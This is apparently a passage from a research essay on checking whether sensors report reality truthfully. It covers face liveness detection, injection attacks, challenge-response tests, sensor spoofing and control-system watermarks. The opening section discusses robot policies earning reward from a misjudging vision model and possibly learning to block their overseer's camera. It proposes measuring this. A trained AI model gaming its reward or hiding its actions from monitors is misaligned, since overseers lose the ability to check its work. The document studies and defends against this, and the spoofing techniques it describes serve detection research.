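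The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and redraw every moment of an attempt. A camera pointed at a real cabinet can't show what the scene would have looked like with the upper drawer untouched. The repair also removes only the credit that comes from objects the instruction doesn't name. In the towel task, the instruction names both the monkey and the towel, so a monkey in the air above the towel would stay there in the new images and could still get the top score.

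*RARM* (2026) describes another repair, which estimates progress by comparing clips of an attempt with a reference video and withholds the reward when the match is uncertain. This should help with ambiguous images, but a confident mistake could still earn a reward. On one set of drawer attempts, Robometer assigned a success probability above 0.6 to 89 percent of wrong-drawer failures and 73 percent of successes, so a simple confidence threshold at that level would have passed a larger share of the failures.

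### Misread images and falsified ones

The drawer images accurately showed an open upper drawer and a middle drawer that was not open far enough. A person looking at them could have seen this, but the vision model misjudged them. By the rough test of Everitt and colleagues, the robot did not tamper with the reward function's input, because the images would have changed if someone had pulled the middle drawer open. Its behaviour still counts as observation tampering in the wide sense, like the factory robot's use of coloured tape.

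The 2017 hand that seemed to hold a ball is a different case, because the single viewpoint misled human viewers. One way to separate the two cases is to ask whether a careful person could get the right answer from the same images. If so, the judge scored them wrongly and needs better training. Luo and colleagues suggest training on examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object. A second camera would help little in the drawer case, since it would show the same open drawer to the same faulty judge. If a careful person would also be fooled, a better judge won't be enough, and the overseer needs another view or sensor.

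Some cases fall in between. Lee and colleagues describe the last frame of the monkey video as ambiguous because it doesn't clearly show whether the toy is resting on the towel. The Gemini model should have been less certain, but a side view would have resolved the ambiguity. The score of 5 out of 5 for the closed drawer was a clearer misreading.

No robot study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether a policy trained on a vision model's scores learns to block the camera or exploit its angle, but there are reasons to suspect that it could. Schroeder and colleagues list three recurring sources of error in the models they tested, including incomplete views that leave an object's state unclear. *MARVL* (2026) reports that a vision-language model's internal representations of simulated robot tasks cluster by camera viewpoint rather than by task. This shows that viewpoint strongly affects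 such models, but not that a robot has learned to exploit it. The Camera Dropbox agents of Farquhar and colleagues did learn to block a camera, but in a small gridworld with no vision model.

The drawer experiment would be a good place to look for a policy that blocks its overseer's view. The reward camera is separate from the two cameras that the policy uses, so the arm could block it without blinding itself. The simulator also tracks where everything is, so researchers could count how often the arm hides the middle drawer from the reward camera before and after training on Robometer, and compare the change with the one produced by training on true completion. The existing labels record only which drawer moved, not whether the camera could see it.

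## How face recognition detects photographs, masks and injected video

Nothing in the drawer experiment checked whether the reward camera had a true view of the cabinet. Many face recognition systems run a similar check on every user, because some people hold up photographs or wear masks. Developers have standard measures of how often the check fails, and independent laboratories have published results for dozens of products.

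### The right face without the person

A face matcher estimates whether a new image and a stored one show the same person. If someone holds a photograph of Alice up to the camera, the matcher can correctly match it to her stored image, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she is there. A more accurate matcher would not prevent this mistake and might even match the photograph more reliably.

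Masks can also fool face recognition. *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image* (Raha and Chae, 2025) cites a 2018 experiment in which three face recognition networks mistook custom silicone masks for the people they portrayed 57.9, 22.6 and 42.1 percent of the time. *Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (Kuznetsov, Frontoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the same line of research and adds that each system accepted masks at least ten times as often as it confused one person with another.

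Face recognition needs a second check to verify that a living person is in front of the camera. NIST lists presentation attack detection among its measures against identity theft, as a way to confirm "the genuine presence of the applicant". The check matters most when people use their own phones at home, where no attendant can notice a mask.

The simplest attacks use a printed photograph, or a phone or tablet that displays a photograph or replays a video. Masks range from a paper print to flexible silicone that covers the whole head. These are all presentation attacks. An injection attack, which bypasses the camera, may use an old recording of the real person or a computer-generated video.

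### Signs of a fake in an ordinary image

A passive detector works only with images the camera has already taken, and the user doesn't have to blink or turn their head. It needs no special hardware, so a passport office can run it on a photograph a shop took with an ordinary camera.

Early detectors relied on texture. Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, name local binary patterns as a typical method. For each pixel, the program notes which of the eight neighbouring pixels are at least as bright, which gives one of 256 possible codes. It then counts how often each code occurs in the face. Printing an image or showing it on a screen changes its fine grain, which changes the counts. A second program learns which counts are typical of real skin. In one early study that Kuznetsov and colleagues cite, the method's error rate, averaged over missed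 attacks and false alarms, was about 15 percent on three types of attack.

Filming a picture leaves other traces. When a camera films a screen, its pixel grid overlaps the screen's, which can produce wavy bands. Glass and glossy paper reflect light as flat surfaces do, whereas the highlights on a real face follow the curves of the nose and forehead. A picture of a picture may also have distorted colours, extra blur or unusual noise. All these signs weaken as printers and screens improve.

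A detector can also look for a pulse in video. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin and slightly changes how much light the skin absorbs. The change is too small to see, but a program can average the skin's colour in each frame and search for a rhythm. At 60 beats per minute and 30 frames per second, the rhythm should repeat every 30 frames. A paper or silicone mask has no such rhythm. But movement and changes in lighting can hide a real pulse, and a good recording on a screen might reproduce one. Raha and Chae cite a 2018 system that estimated both the pulse and the depth of the face from video. Its average error was about 28 percent on two datasets it had not trained on.

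Most recent detectors are neural networks that learn which cues to use from labelled examples of real faces and fakes. Raha and Chae built a small one and included some of the background in its training images, because a photograph often brings a strip of paper or the edge of a screen into view. On their own dataset of 60 people, the network's average error was 2.7 percent. The background is a good cue, but it disappears when the photograph fills the image.

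Developers can also train a network only on real faces and have it flag anything unusual. They then don't need examples of every attack, but they do need a wide enough variety of real faces, or the network will flag real people who are poorly lit.

### Two error rates and a list of attack types

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test these detectors. Testers choose specific types of attack and report, for each type, the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine (the attack miss rate). They also report the share of genuine presentations that the detector rejects as attacks (the false alarm rate).

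A detector usually produces a score, and its owner sets a threshold T above which the system rejects the user. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, define the two rates for NIST's tests as

attack miss rate = share of attacks of one type that score below T

false alarm rate = share of genuine presentations that score T or more

Raising T reduces false alarms and lets more attacks through. A detector that accepts everyone has no false alarms but misses every attack, so testers fix one rate, often at 1 percent, and report the other. An airport might limit false alarms because almost all travellers are genuine. If ten out of 100,000 travellers are attackers, a false alarm rate of 1 percent stops about 1,000 genuine travellers. A bank might instead limit missed attacks and accept that more customers will have to try again.

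An invented example shows why the miss rates have to stay separate. Suppose a laboratory tests a detector on 1,000 attacks:

| Attack type | Attacks | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Screen replay | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Paper mask | 75 | 3 | 4% |
| Silicone mask | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| All attacks | 1,000 | 37 | 3.7% |

The overall miss rate is 3.7 percent, but the detector misses every silicone mask. The average depends on how many attacks of each type the laboratory filmed. With 250 of each, the same detector would miss 26.5 percent. Attackers choose which types to use, so the highest miss rate is a better guide to the danger than the average. Robometer's weakness on wrong-drawer failures was similarly hard to see in its overall AUROC, because most failures in the test were easier to detect.

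### NIST's test of 82 detectors

NIST received 82 passive detectors from 45 developers in early 2023. It ran them on its own computers, using about 21,000 genuine images and 20,000 attacks of nine types that the developers could not see. Every type was publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for it. NIST later named only the types that several developers' products detected well, and kept the others secret to discourage developers from tuning their products to the test.

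The table gives results for still images in which the attacker tries to pass as someone else. Each detector's threshold allows a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

| Attack type | Attack images | Miss rate, best detector | Miss rate, tenth-best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen, edges visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Print or screen, edges out of view | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% |
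| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 1,119 | 7% | 47% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | 13% | 59% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |

Four detectors missed none of the prints and screens when the edges were visible. When the image was zoomed in to hide the edges and the attacker's hands, every detector's error rate rose. Some of the good results must therefore have come from recognizing a frame or a hand rather than anything about the face. Even a detector that missed none of the 207 silicone mask images could have a true miss rate of up to about 1.4 percent, assuming the images were independent.

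Most detectors missed more than half of the type 4 attacks. The tenth-best missed 59 percent, and the 72 below it, including the detector with the lowest miss rate on type 1, missed at least that many. Tightening the threshold enough to miss only 1 percent of type 4 attacks would make even the best detector for that purpose reject 20 percent of genuine users.

Performance also depended on what developers had designed a detector to find. NIST separately tested detection of evasion, in which people try not to be recognized as themselves, and 27 of the detectors had a function for it. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the best evasion function missed 62 percent of the same type 4 images, while the best impersonation function missed 13 percent. Ngan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that the functions may target specific types of attack.

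Adding the scores of four of the more accurate detectors gave better results than the best single detector on every type of impersonation attack. Many detectors also did better with video than with a still image from the same session. One missed 9 percent of attacks in the still images and 3 percent in the videos. Another detector missed more attacks in the videos, 4 percent compared with 1 percent in the still images, but the comparison included only 79 impersonation videos, so a difference of three percentage points is two or three videos.

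The test used a fixed collection of images and no live users, so it cannot show how well an attacker could do by changing the fake after each rejection, or how often the detectors would reject honest people using different phones in different rooms.

### Tests for the Department of Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security has studied that second problem. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive detectors on photographs of 634 paid volunteers, taken with three models of smartphone. About half of the volunteers took photographs with a staff member's help, once in office light and once in near darkness. All of them used an app that took the photograph automatically, in light about as bright as the office light but warmer in colour.

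The vendors aimed for a false alarm rate of 1 percent when they set their detectors. The researchers considered a detector acceptable if its rate stayed below 3 percent on all three phones. They also fitted a statistical model to estimate the rate for a typical detector.

| Condition | Acceptable detectors | False alarm rate of a typical detector |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff help | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
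| Automatic capture, no staff help | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, staff help | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

Only one detector was acceptable in all three conditions. The worst failures were much larger than the typical ones. Another detector rejected no genuine users in office light on any phone, but in low light it rejected 66 percent of them on an iPhone 14, 38 percent on a Google Pixel 7 and 4 percent on a Samsung Galaxy S22. A test with one phone in a well-lit room would have made this detector look nearly perfect.

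The experiment included no attacks, so it does not show whether the one robust detector catches them well. The false alarms still affect security. Howard and colleagues point out that a system's owner may respond to complaints from honest users by loosening the threshold. The looser threshold applies everywhere, so the detector also catches fewer attacks in good light.

The department's Remote Identity Validation Rally measured both kinds of error. The trade news site Biometric Update reported the results in *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Of 12 passive detectors, eight met the required false alarm rate, but only one, from Paravision, met the required attack miss rate. It missed 1.7 percent of attacks and had a false alarm rate below 0.5 percent. Three of the six systems that required users to interact met the required miss rate. The site judged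 the technology far less mature than face matching.

In an earlier round with 15 passive detectors, Paravision's missed 3.3 percent of attacks and had a false alarm rate of 0.3 percent, according to a company announcement covered in Biometric Update's *Paravision scores leading combined error rate in DHS S&T’s liveness detection demo*. The two rates total 3.6 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for the next-best detector. The lower miss rate in the later round may reflect a better detector or a different set of attacks. In both rounds, the best product did much better than most of the others, so a buyer can't assume that a commercial detector works because the best one does.

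### Attacks that were absent from training

A trained detector may learn the peculiarities of its examples instead of features common to all fakes. Kuznetsov and colleagues report 99.9 percent average accuracy for their best network after training it on a combination of datasets. They also warn that accuracy in this field can fall from over 95 percent to under 50 on a type of attack absent from the detector's training data. One earlier system they cite had an average error of about 4 percent on several datasets but about 40 percent on a dataset from a different source, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

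Manasa and colleagues tested this with a new kind of mask, which has a face printed on stretchy nylon and fits closely over the wearer's head. They bought 28 of these masks from a seller on Etsy. They used an iPhone 11 Pro to film the masks on people and mannequins, and extracted 51,218 attack images. For comparison, they took 3,760 images of 100 people without masks.

They then tested five published detectors without further training. Each detector had four versions, each trained on a different three of four public datasets, none of which contained the nylon masks. The table gives the average equal error rate for masks worn by people. This is the error rate at the threshold where missed attacks and false alarms occur at the same rate.

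| Detector | Mask on the face | Mask on the back of the head |
|---|---|---|
| CF | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| DGUA | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| FLIP | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| LMFD | 12.6% | 9.2% |
| GACD | 17.4% | 28.4% |

Detectors therefore often fail on unfamiliar attacks, but not always. The best ones may have succeeded because a nylon mask shares some features with the fakes they were trained on. The mask is a printed image, and Manasa and colleagues observed that the fabric blurs and stretches the face and removes fine texture. A mask made in a completely different way might not show these signs.

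The results depended on the training data as well as the method. For GACD with the mask on the back of the head, the standard deviation across the four versions was 32 percentage points, larger than the average error. GACD must have worked far better with some combinations of datasets than with others, and its developers could not have known which would suit a mask they had never seen.

The equal error rate also makes a detector look better than it would in use. Manasa and colleagues could find the threshold where the two errors balance because they already had the scores for the nylon masks, but the owner of a real system has to set the threshold before the new attack appears. A small change in the share of masks the detector is allowed to miss can greatly change how many genuine images it rejects. When mannequins wore the masks, CF had an equal error rate of 6.7 percent. With the threshold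 set to miss 10 percent of the masks, it rejected 4.8 percent of genuine images on average, but with the threshold set to miss 5 percent, it rejected 29.5 percent.

### Video that bypasses the camera

Suppose an attacker has a clear video of Alice that her own phone recorded last month. If the attacker plays it on a tablet in front of a camera, a passive detector may detect the screen. If the attacker instead feeds the file directly into the system as though it came from the camera, there is no screen to detect, and the skin texture, reflections and pulse are all real. Even if the detector correctly classifies the video as showing a living person, the system will be wrong about who is in front of the camera now.

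Video made by a face-generating program may contain traces of that program, and a detector can search injected video for them. But a new generator may leave different traces, or none that the detector can pick up, and the search for printed texture has the same weakness. This method also cannot detect a genuine recording that has been injected.

Injection is also easier to repeat. An attacker who can feed data into a system can do so repeatedly, without having to hold up a photograph or put on a mask each time. Experts from the European Association for Biometrics make this point in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. They add that border control systems generally resist presentation attacks well, but their growing reliance on digital transmission could expose them to injection.

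The system therefore needs evidence about where the data came from, in addition to evidence about what the image shows. One way to provide it is authenticated capture, in which the camera signs its images:

1. The server sends the device a random number that it will use only once.
2. The camera takes the picture. A protected chip combines the image data with the random number and computes a digital signature, using a secret key that never leaves the chip.
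3. The server checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has changed the image, or has sent an old image signed with an earlier number, the check fails.

The signature has to be made close to the sensor. If an app signs the video after receiving it, an attacker who has replaced the camera's feed will get a valid signature on false video. The experts from the European association think it is technically possible to sign video in the camera's own firmware, but unlikely that this will become compulsory soon, because many webcams and built-in cameras remain unprotected. They also suggest that software could look for unusual behaviour that reveals tampering with the data in transit.

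A system that faces both injected video and presentation attacks needs presentation attack detection as well as image signing. A signature shows which camera produced an image and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the camera was pointed at a real face. If someone holds a photograph of Alice up to a camera that signs its images, the camera will produce an authentic image of a photograph.

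### Injection standards in 2026

Standards for injection are much newer than those for photographs and masks. The European standards body CEN approved CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification for detecting injection attacks, in October 2024. The approval is provisional, with an initial term of three years. In 2026, CEN/TS 18099 was still the only specification in use for testing resistance to injection, according to Biometric Update. Another European specification, ETSI TS 119 461, covers remote identity checks and requires providers to test for injection and document the results.

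The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, starts from the European document. Experts in biometrics and in information security are writing it together because injection is partly a computer security problem, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. The international biometrics committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 37, calls the standard "urgently needed" in its *SC 37 Business Plan 2025* (2026). In June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed it as a working draft. Publication is planned for 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), an article sponsored by iBeta, a laboratory that already tests products against the European specification. A separate international standard, on testing detectors of biometric deepfakes, is at an even earlier stage. ISO's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*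 lists it as an approved project.

In the United States, NIST's July 2025 revision of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* includes requirements for detecting injection attacks. In 2026, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, published criteria that let auditors check compliance (Biometric Update, *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*). According to iProov (2025), a company that sells liveness detection, services that log users in by face must establish the performance and integrity of the sensor and its device.

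Both CEN/TS 18099 and the international draft exclude the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the protected chips that can hold a camera's signing key. A product that relies on signed images can therefore pass an injection test without the testers evaluating the chip, so a buyer needs separate evidence that the key is safe.

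## Testing a sensor's report by changing the scene

A passive detector can only check what it receives for flaws, so a good enough fake gets through. In challenge-response, the verifier makes a random change, works out how it should affect the sensor's report, and rejects any report that doesn't show that effect. The random number in a signed image is a simple challenge, but it shows only that the camera made the image recently. Changing the scene itself can also test what is in front of the sensor.

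### What a challenge needs

Suppose a guard watching a corridor on a monitor suspects that a thief has replaced the live picture with a recording. The guard switches the corridor light off for a moment. If the picture stays bright, it is not live. If it goes dark, it is probably live, although a thief who noticed the light go out might have darkened the recording to match.

The guard's test works only under three conditions:

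1. **The thief can't predict the change.** If the light goes off every hour on the hour, a recording from the previous day will show the same thing.
2. **The thief can't reproduce its effect in time.** Darkening a recording takes a moment, and the guard has to be able to notice the delay.
3. **The guard knows what an honest picture would show.** If the corridor has a window that the guard has forgotten about, a live picture will stay bright at noon and look like a fake.

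If the verifier picks each change from N equally likely ones, a fake prepared in advance matches k changes in a row with probability 1/Nᵏ. Ten flashes that are each red or green give the thief one chance in 1,024. These odds don't apply to a thief who can see each flash and copy it quickly instead of guessing, which is why much of the engineering concerns the time limit.

A challenge also fails to detect a fake that responds to it as the real thing would. If the thief stands a cardboard figure in the corridor, the light falls on the figure too, so the live picture passes the test.

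### Asking a face to move

Many face recognition systems prompt the user to blink, smile or turn their head. A photograph can't do this, and an old video is unlikely to show the right movements in the right order. A real-time face swap can make the requested movements, because it replaces the attacker's face with Alice's in live video and copies the attacker's movements. The attacker then injects the result through a virtual camera, which is software that other programs treat as a webcam.

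Correct movement alone is therefore weak evidence, but an awkward movement may still cause visible errors in the fake face. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested this with six volunteers, who recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks. For the attacks, they used two public programs, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion, to impersonate 24 people. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then performed five to nine actions in random order. A passive detector that had not trained on either program's output scored the video.

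On the footage of people holding still, the detector's AUROC was 0.878. When the researchers averaged its scores over the actions, the figure rose to 0.988. Part of that gain may simply come from having more footage, since an average over at least five actions is less noisy than one two-second clip. The experiment had no condition in which people held still for just as long. Scores for single actions give a less impressive picture:

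| Requested action | AUROC, DeepFaceLive | AUROC, FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

With only six volunteers, most of these differences from holding still could be chance. Only one has a 95 percent interval that excludes zero, and it shows that covering part of the face made FaceFusion's output harder to detect. The researchers ran FaceFusion with an optional feature that leaves hands and other objects in front of the face unaltered. This probably explains the result, but they did not repeat the test with the feature off. A challenge that exposed older programs may therefore help an attacker who uses a newer one.

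The complete system, which also required users to finish every action in time, missed two of the 72 attacks (2.8 percent) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1 percent).

Responses were also slower during attacks. The median time to complete an action was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive. Firc and colleagues attribute part of this delay to the face-swap software and the virtual camera. But people's reaction times vary by more than a second, and the average time in a session separated attacks from genuine use with an AUROC of only 0.732. The researchers also discarded sessions that timed out and did not record how many there were, so their figures cover only completed attempts.

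### Coloured light from the screen

A face reflects a change in light far faster than a person can respond to an instruction. In *Face Flashing*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) use the phone's screen to light the user's face with random colours while the front camera films it. The user also has to make a requested expression, but the main test is whether the face reflects the right colours at the right moment.

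For each colour channel, the brightness I of a point on the face is roughly the light E that falls on it times the share R that it reflects:

I = E × R

Dividing two measurements removes one of the unknowns. If the program compares the same point under two lights, the reflectance R cancels and leaves I₁/I₂ = E₁/E₂. This ratio depends only on the light, so the program can check that it matches the colours on the screen. If it compares two points under the same light, E cancels and leaves the ratio of their reflectances, which depends on the surface, including its texture and shape. A neural network uses the pattern of these ratios to tell a face from a flat screen.

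To measure delay, the program flashes a band of a second colour across a quarter of the screen's height. A screen draws its picture row by row, so at 60 pictures per second the band takes 1/240 of a second to appear. The camera also reads its image strip by strip, and only the strips it reads during that time should show the band's light. The program uses those strips to estimate where on the screen the band was. If the response is late, the light appears in the wrong strips and the estimate is wrong. Tang and colleagues calculate that an attacker has less than 1/480 of a second, about two milliseconds, to detect the colour, produce a matching face and display it. By comparison, one frame of ordinary video at 30 frames per second lasts 33 milliseconds.

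With eight colours and ten flashes, the chance of guessing the whole sequence is below one in a billion. The researchers also tested the shape check alone on 3,000 frames of real faces and 3,000 frames of screens replaying videos of faces. It misjudged 75 of the real frames and none of the fakes. Accuracy fell to 97.3 percent when people walked down a slope outside at night, and to about 60 percent under the most violent shaking.

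These fakes were fairly simple. To test the timing, the researchers placed a laptop in front of the phone, showing live video from the laptop's own camera, and found a clear delay compared with a mirror. They did not build the fast camera and display that a determined attacker would need. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the phone. An attacker who controls the phone could learn the colours in advance and inject a matching video, which the two-millisecond limit would not stop. They therefore recommend the method for devices that an owner can guard, such as cash machines and door locks, and for phones only if special hardware protects them.

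The 2021 survey *Deep Learning meets Liveness Detection* describes a later method that uses the reflections both to estimate the depth of the face and to decode the random light sequence. Decoding the sequence ties the depth estimate to the current session, so an attacker can't reuse reflections from an earlier one.

### Listening for silence

Active sensors, such as radar and ultrasonic rangefinders, emit a signal and measure what returns. An attacker can fool one by transmitting a false echo. PyCRA, a method first published in 2015, detects this by switching off the sensor's own signal at random moments. The real echo should then die away, so any signal that remains must come from somewhere else.

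In *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016), Shoukry, Martin and colleagues tested PyCRA on the kind of magnetic wheel-speed sensor used in anti-lock brakes. A coil generates a magnetic field next to a toothed metal ring that turns with the wheel. The teeth disturb the field as they pass, and the frequency of the disturbance gives the speed. In a simulation, an attacker made one wheel appear slower than it was while the car braked on ice, and the car skidded off the road.

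A careful attacker listens for the silences and stops transmitting when one begins. But no transmitter stops instantly, so some of the false signal remains for a moment. The difficulty is that the sensor's own signal takes time to fade as well. In one example, it took 35 milliseconds, while the attacker's signal disappeared in two. PyCRA therefore uses a mathematical model of the sensor to predict the fading signal ŷ, subtracts it from the measured signal y, and averages the squared difference over the last T samples:

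g = (1/T) × the sum of (y − ŷ)²

If g exceeds a threshold, which the designer sets according to the sensor's normal noise, the sensor reports an attack.

In more than 30 experiments, the attacker's signal had to continue for about 500 to 700 microseconds into the silence for PyCRA to detect it reliably at 10,000 samples per second. At 30,000 samples per second, 100 to 200 microseconds was enough. Across both rates, that is roughly three to seven samples. Shoukry and colleagues surveyed commercial coils and concluded that any coil powerful enough for the attack would take much longer than 200 microseconds to switch off.

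The attacker also has to notice when a silence ends. PyCRA makes this harder by restarting the signal faintly, so it is hard to distinguish from noise. If the attacker resumes too early, it transmits during the silence, but waiting leaves the sensor with clean readings. Reducing the signal's strength by a factor of β multiplies the attacker's delay by β², so a signal at half strength makes the attacker wait four times as long for the same confidence. The risk of resuming too early also grows with repeated challenges. If it is 1 percent at each challenge, the chance of at least one such mistake in 100 challenges is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent.

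PyCRA can also recover the true speed. The real signal fades as predicted during a silence, so the sensor can ignore frequencies that don't, which come from the attacker. This works only if the attacker's delay is longer, about 10 to 15 milliseconds in most cases.

*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) cites Shin and colleagues, who argue that PyCRA would need very fast sampling and a lot of computation in practice. PyCRA also can't protect an ordinary camera or thermometer, which emits nothing for the designer to switch off. The same survey describes a related method that switches the sensor on and off in a secret sequence and checks that the samples taken while it is on agree with each other.

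PyCRA detects false transmitters, but it also depends on the measured object being genuine. If someone puts a board in front of an ultrasonic rangefinder, the board's echo stops whenever the rangefinder stops transmitting, just as the wall's would, so PyCRA can't detect the substitution.

### Secret nudges in a control system

In a replay attack, an attacker records a factory's sensor readings on a normal day and plays them back while damaging the equipment. Control systems commonly check each reading against a prediction, but this check can fail completely because the controller chooses its actions from the readings. When it receives old readings, it soon repeats its old actions, and the replayed data match the predictions as well as they did the first time.

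*Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) restates the exact condition for detecting a replay. When a replay starts, the controller's internal estimate differs from the one it had when the attacker made the recording. The check will eventually expose the replay if the system's equations make this difference grow, but it is useless if they make the difference shrink.

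The standard remedy, from Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli, is physical watermarking, which adds a small random signal to the controller's commands. Current readings should contain the effect of the current signal, while a recording contains the effect of an old one.

An invented example shows how the test works. A heater corrects a room's temperature once a minute and would return it exactly to the target if nothing else interfered. Draughts change the temperature by a random amount w, with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The controller also adds a secret random nudge φ of the same typical size. The sensor should then report a deviation from the target of

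y = φ + w

When the controller subtracts its latest nudge from a live reading, only the draught remains, with a variance of 0.1² = 0.01. A replayed reading, y′ = φ′ + w′, contains an old nudge and an old draught, so subtracting the current nudge leaves w′ + φ′ − φ. These three random amounts are independent, each with variance 0.01, so the total variance is 0.03.

The test statistic adds up the squared remainders over the last 30 readings and divides by the variance expected from draughts alone:

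g = the sum of (y − φ)² / 0.01

Statisticians call this a chi-squared test. The average of g is 30 for honest readings and 90 during a replay. An alarm threshold of 50.9 gives false alarms in 1 percent of honest windows, and the test then catches 97 percent of replays. The cost is a less stable temperature:

| Typical size of nudge | Average squared deviation from target | Average g during a replay | Replays caught in 30 readings |
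|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 30 | 1% |
| 0.05 degrees | 0.0125 | 45 | 28% |
| 0.1 degrees | 0.020 | 90 | 97% |

Without a nudge, the test catches replays only as often as it raises false alarms. The larger nudge doubles the temperature's average squared deviation. The smaller one increases it by only a quarter but takes longer to detect replays, since the controller would need about 200 readings to catch 96 percent of them.

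This compromise recurs in research on watermarks. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats the choice of watermark as an optimization problem and measures the loss in control quality with a standard formula. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) compares detectors when the watermark raises the control cost 15, 45 and 95 percent above the optimum. Nonlinear systems have the same problem. According to *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026), a watermark inevitably affects performance because it directly disturbs the equipment.

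A broken thermometer can also raise g, so a large g doesn't prove an attack. The 2017 paper tests another detector, which measures whether the readings still correlate with the watermark. When a simulated sensor developed a fault, the chi-squared test raised an alarm but the correlation test did not, because the faulty readings still contained the watermark. The correlation test is therefore better at separating faults from attacks, but an operator who wants to detect any false reading would need both tests.

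The watermark also has to stay secret. An attacker who could read each nudge in time and knew how the room responds to heat could add the expected effect to the recording.

### Lights with a hidden code

The corridor guard's light switch is easy to notice. *Noise-Coded Illumination* (Michael, Hao and colleagues, 2025) hides the challenge by making lamps flicker in a secret random pattern too faint for most people to see. Any camera in the room records the pattern, including strangers' cameras. The method is meant for checking later whether someone has edited a video of a speech or interview.

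If a lamp has a steady brightness l and a code c(t), a point that reflects a share r of its light has the brightness

y(t) = (l + c(t)) × r + n(t)

where n(t) is the camera's noise. Someone who knows the code can recover r by multiplying each frame's brightness by the code, adding up the products and dividing by the sum of c(t)². The code averages zero and has no connection with the noise, so over many frames the other terms nearly cancel.

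Suppose the code changes a white wall's brightness by one level on average, and the camera's noise is three levels. The code is too faint to see in any single frame, but over 450 frames, a window the researchers often use, the error in r falls to 3/√450, or about 0.14. The wall has an r of 1, while an object a forger pasted into the video has an r near 0, because the lamp never lit it. Repeating the calculation for every pixel gives a picture of the room as that lamp alone would light it, in which pasted objects appear black.

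The code also shows when each frame was recorded. The analyst finds this time by matching the video against the record of the code. If someone has removed a sentence, the matching time jumps at the cut, and the size of the jump gives the length of the missing part. In an edited version of a staged interview, this method revealed that the answers were recorded before the questions.

Michael and colleagues tested the method in nine real scenes, including a public event where an audience of more than 100 did not notice the flicker. They tried several attacks by forgers who knew about the method. Most of these attacks left visible traces, because a small error in the forger's estimate of the code leaves part of the original picture behind. Even a forger with the exact code would have to make the false object look right under each lamp separately.

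The method works less well in strong sunlight and deep shadow. It also works less well on anything that keeps moving, because recording 450 frames takes 15 seconds at 30 frames per second. Edits that change only a surface's colour or brightness are especially hard to detect, because the altered pixels still carry the code. A printed photograph held up in the room would also pass as part of the scene, because it reflects the coded light like any other object.

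Two related methods use other properties of light. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) switches LED lamps between two mixtures of colours at 15 frames per second. Both mixtures look white to people, but ordinary cameras record them differently. *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI* (2026) uses the flicker that mains electricity already causes, at 100 or 120 times per second. The exact frequency drifts in the same way across a whole power grid, so an analyst can date a video by comparing its flicker with a log of the grid's frequency. Nobody can know the drift in advance, but it isn't secret, because anyone connected to the grid can measure it. The framework counts a matching flicker as evidence that a video is authentic, but doesn't count a missing one as evidence of forgery.

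### Probing a grasp

A robot can test a report that it is holding an object by moving the object. Murray, Gupta and Cakmak tried this in *Learning to Grasp in Clutter with Interactive Visual Failure Prediction*, using a robot that picks items from tightly packed warehouse bins. After each grasp, a fixed program lifts and pulls the item slightly without removing it from the bin. A neural network uses the video from the robot's wrist camera to predict whether the pick will succeed.

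The researchers trained the network on 975 successful grasps and 961 failed ones, which people had labelled after watching the probe. They then compared networks that saw different amounts of movement:

| What the network saw | Accuracy, familiar objects | Accuracy, new objects |
|---|---|---|
| No probe | 46% | 41% |
| 0.5-second probe | 72% | 64% |
| 1-second probe | 81% | 75% |
| 2-second probe | 94% | 90% |

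Without the probe, the network did no better than guessing would on an equal mix of successes and failures. The still view often lacks the answer because other items hide the gripper, but two seconds of movement revealed most of the missing information.

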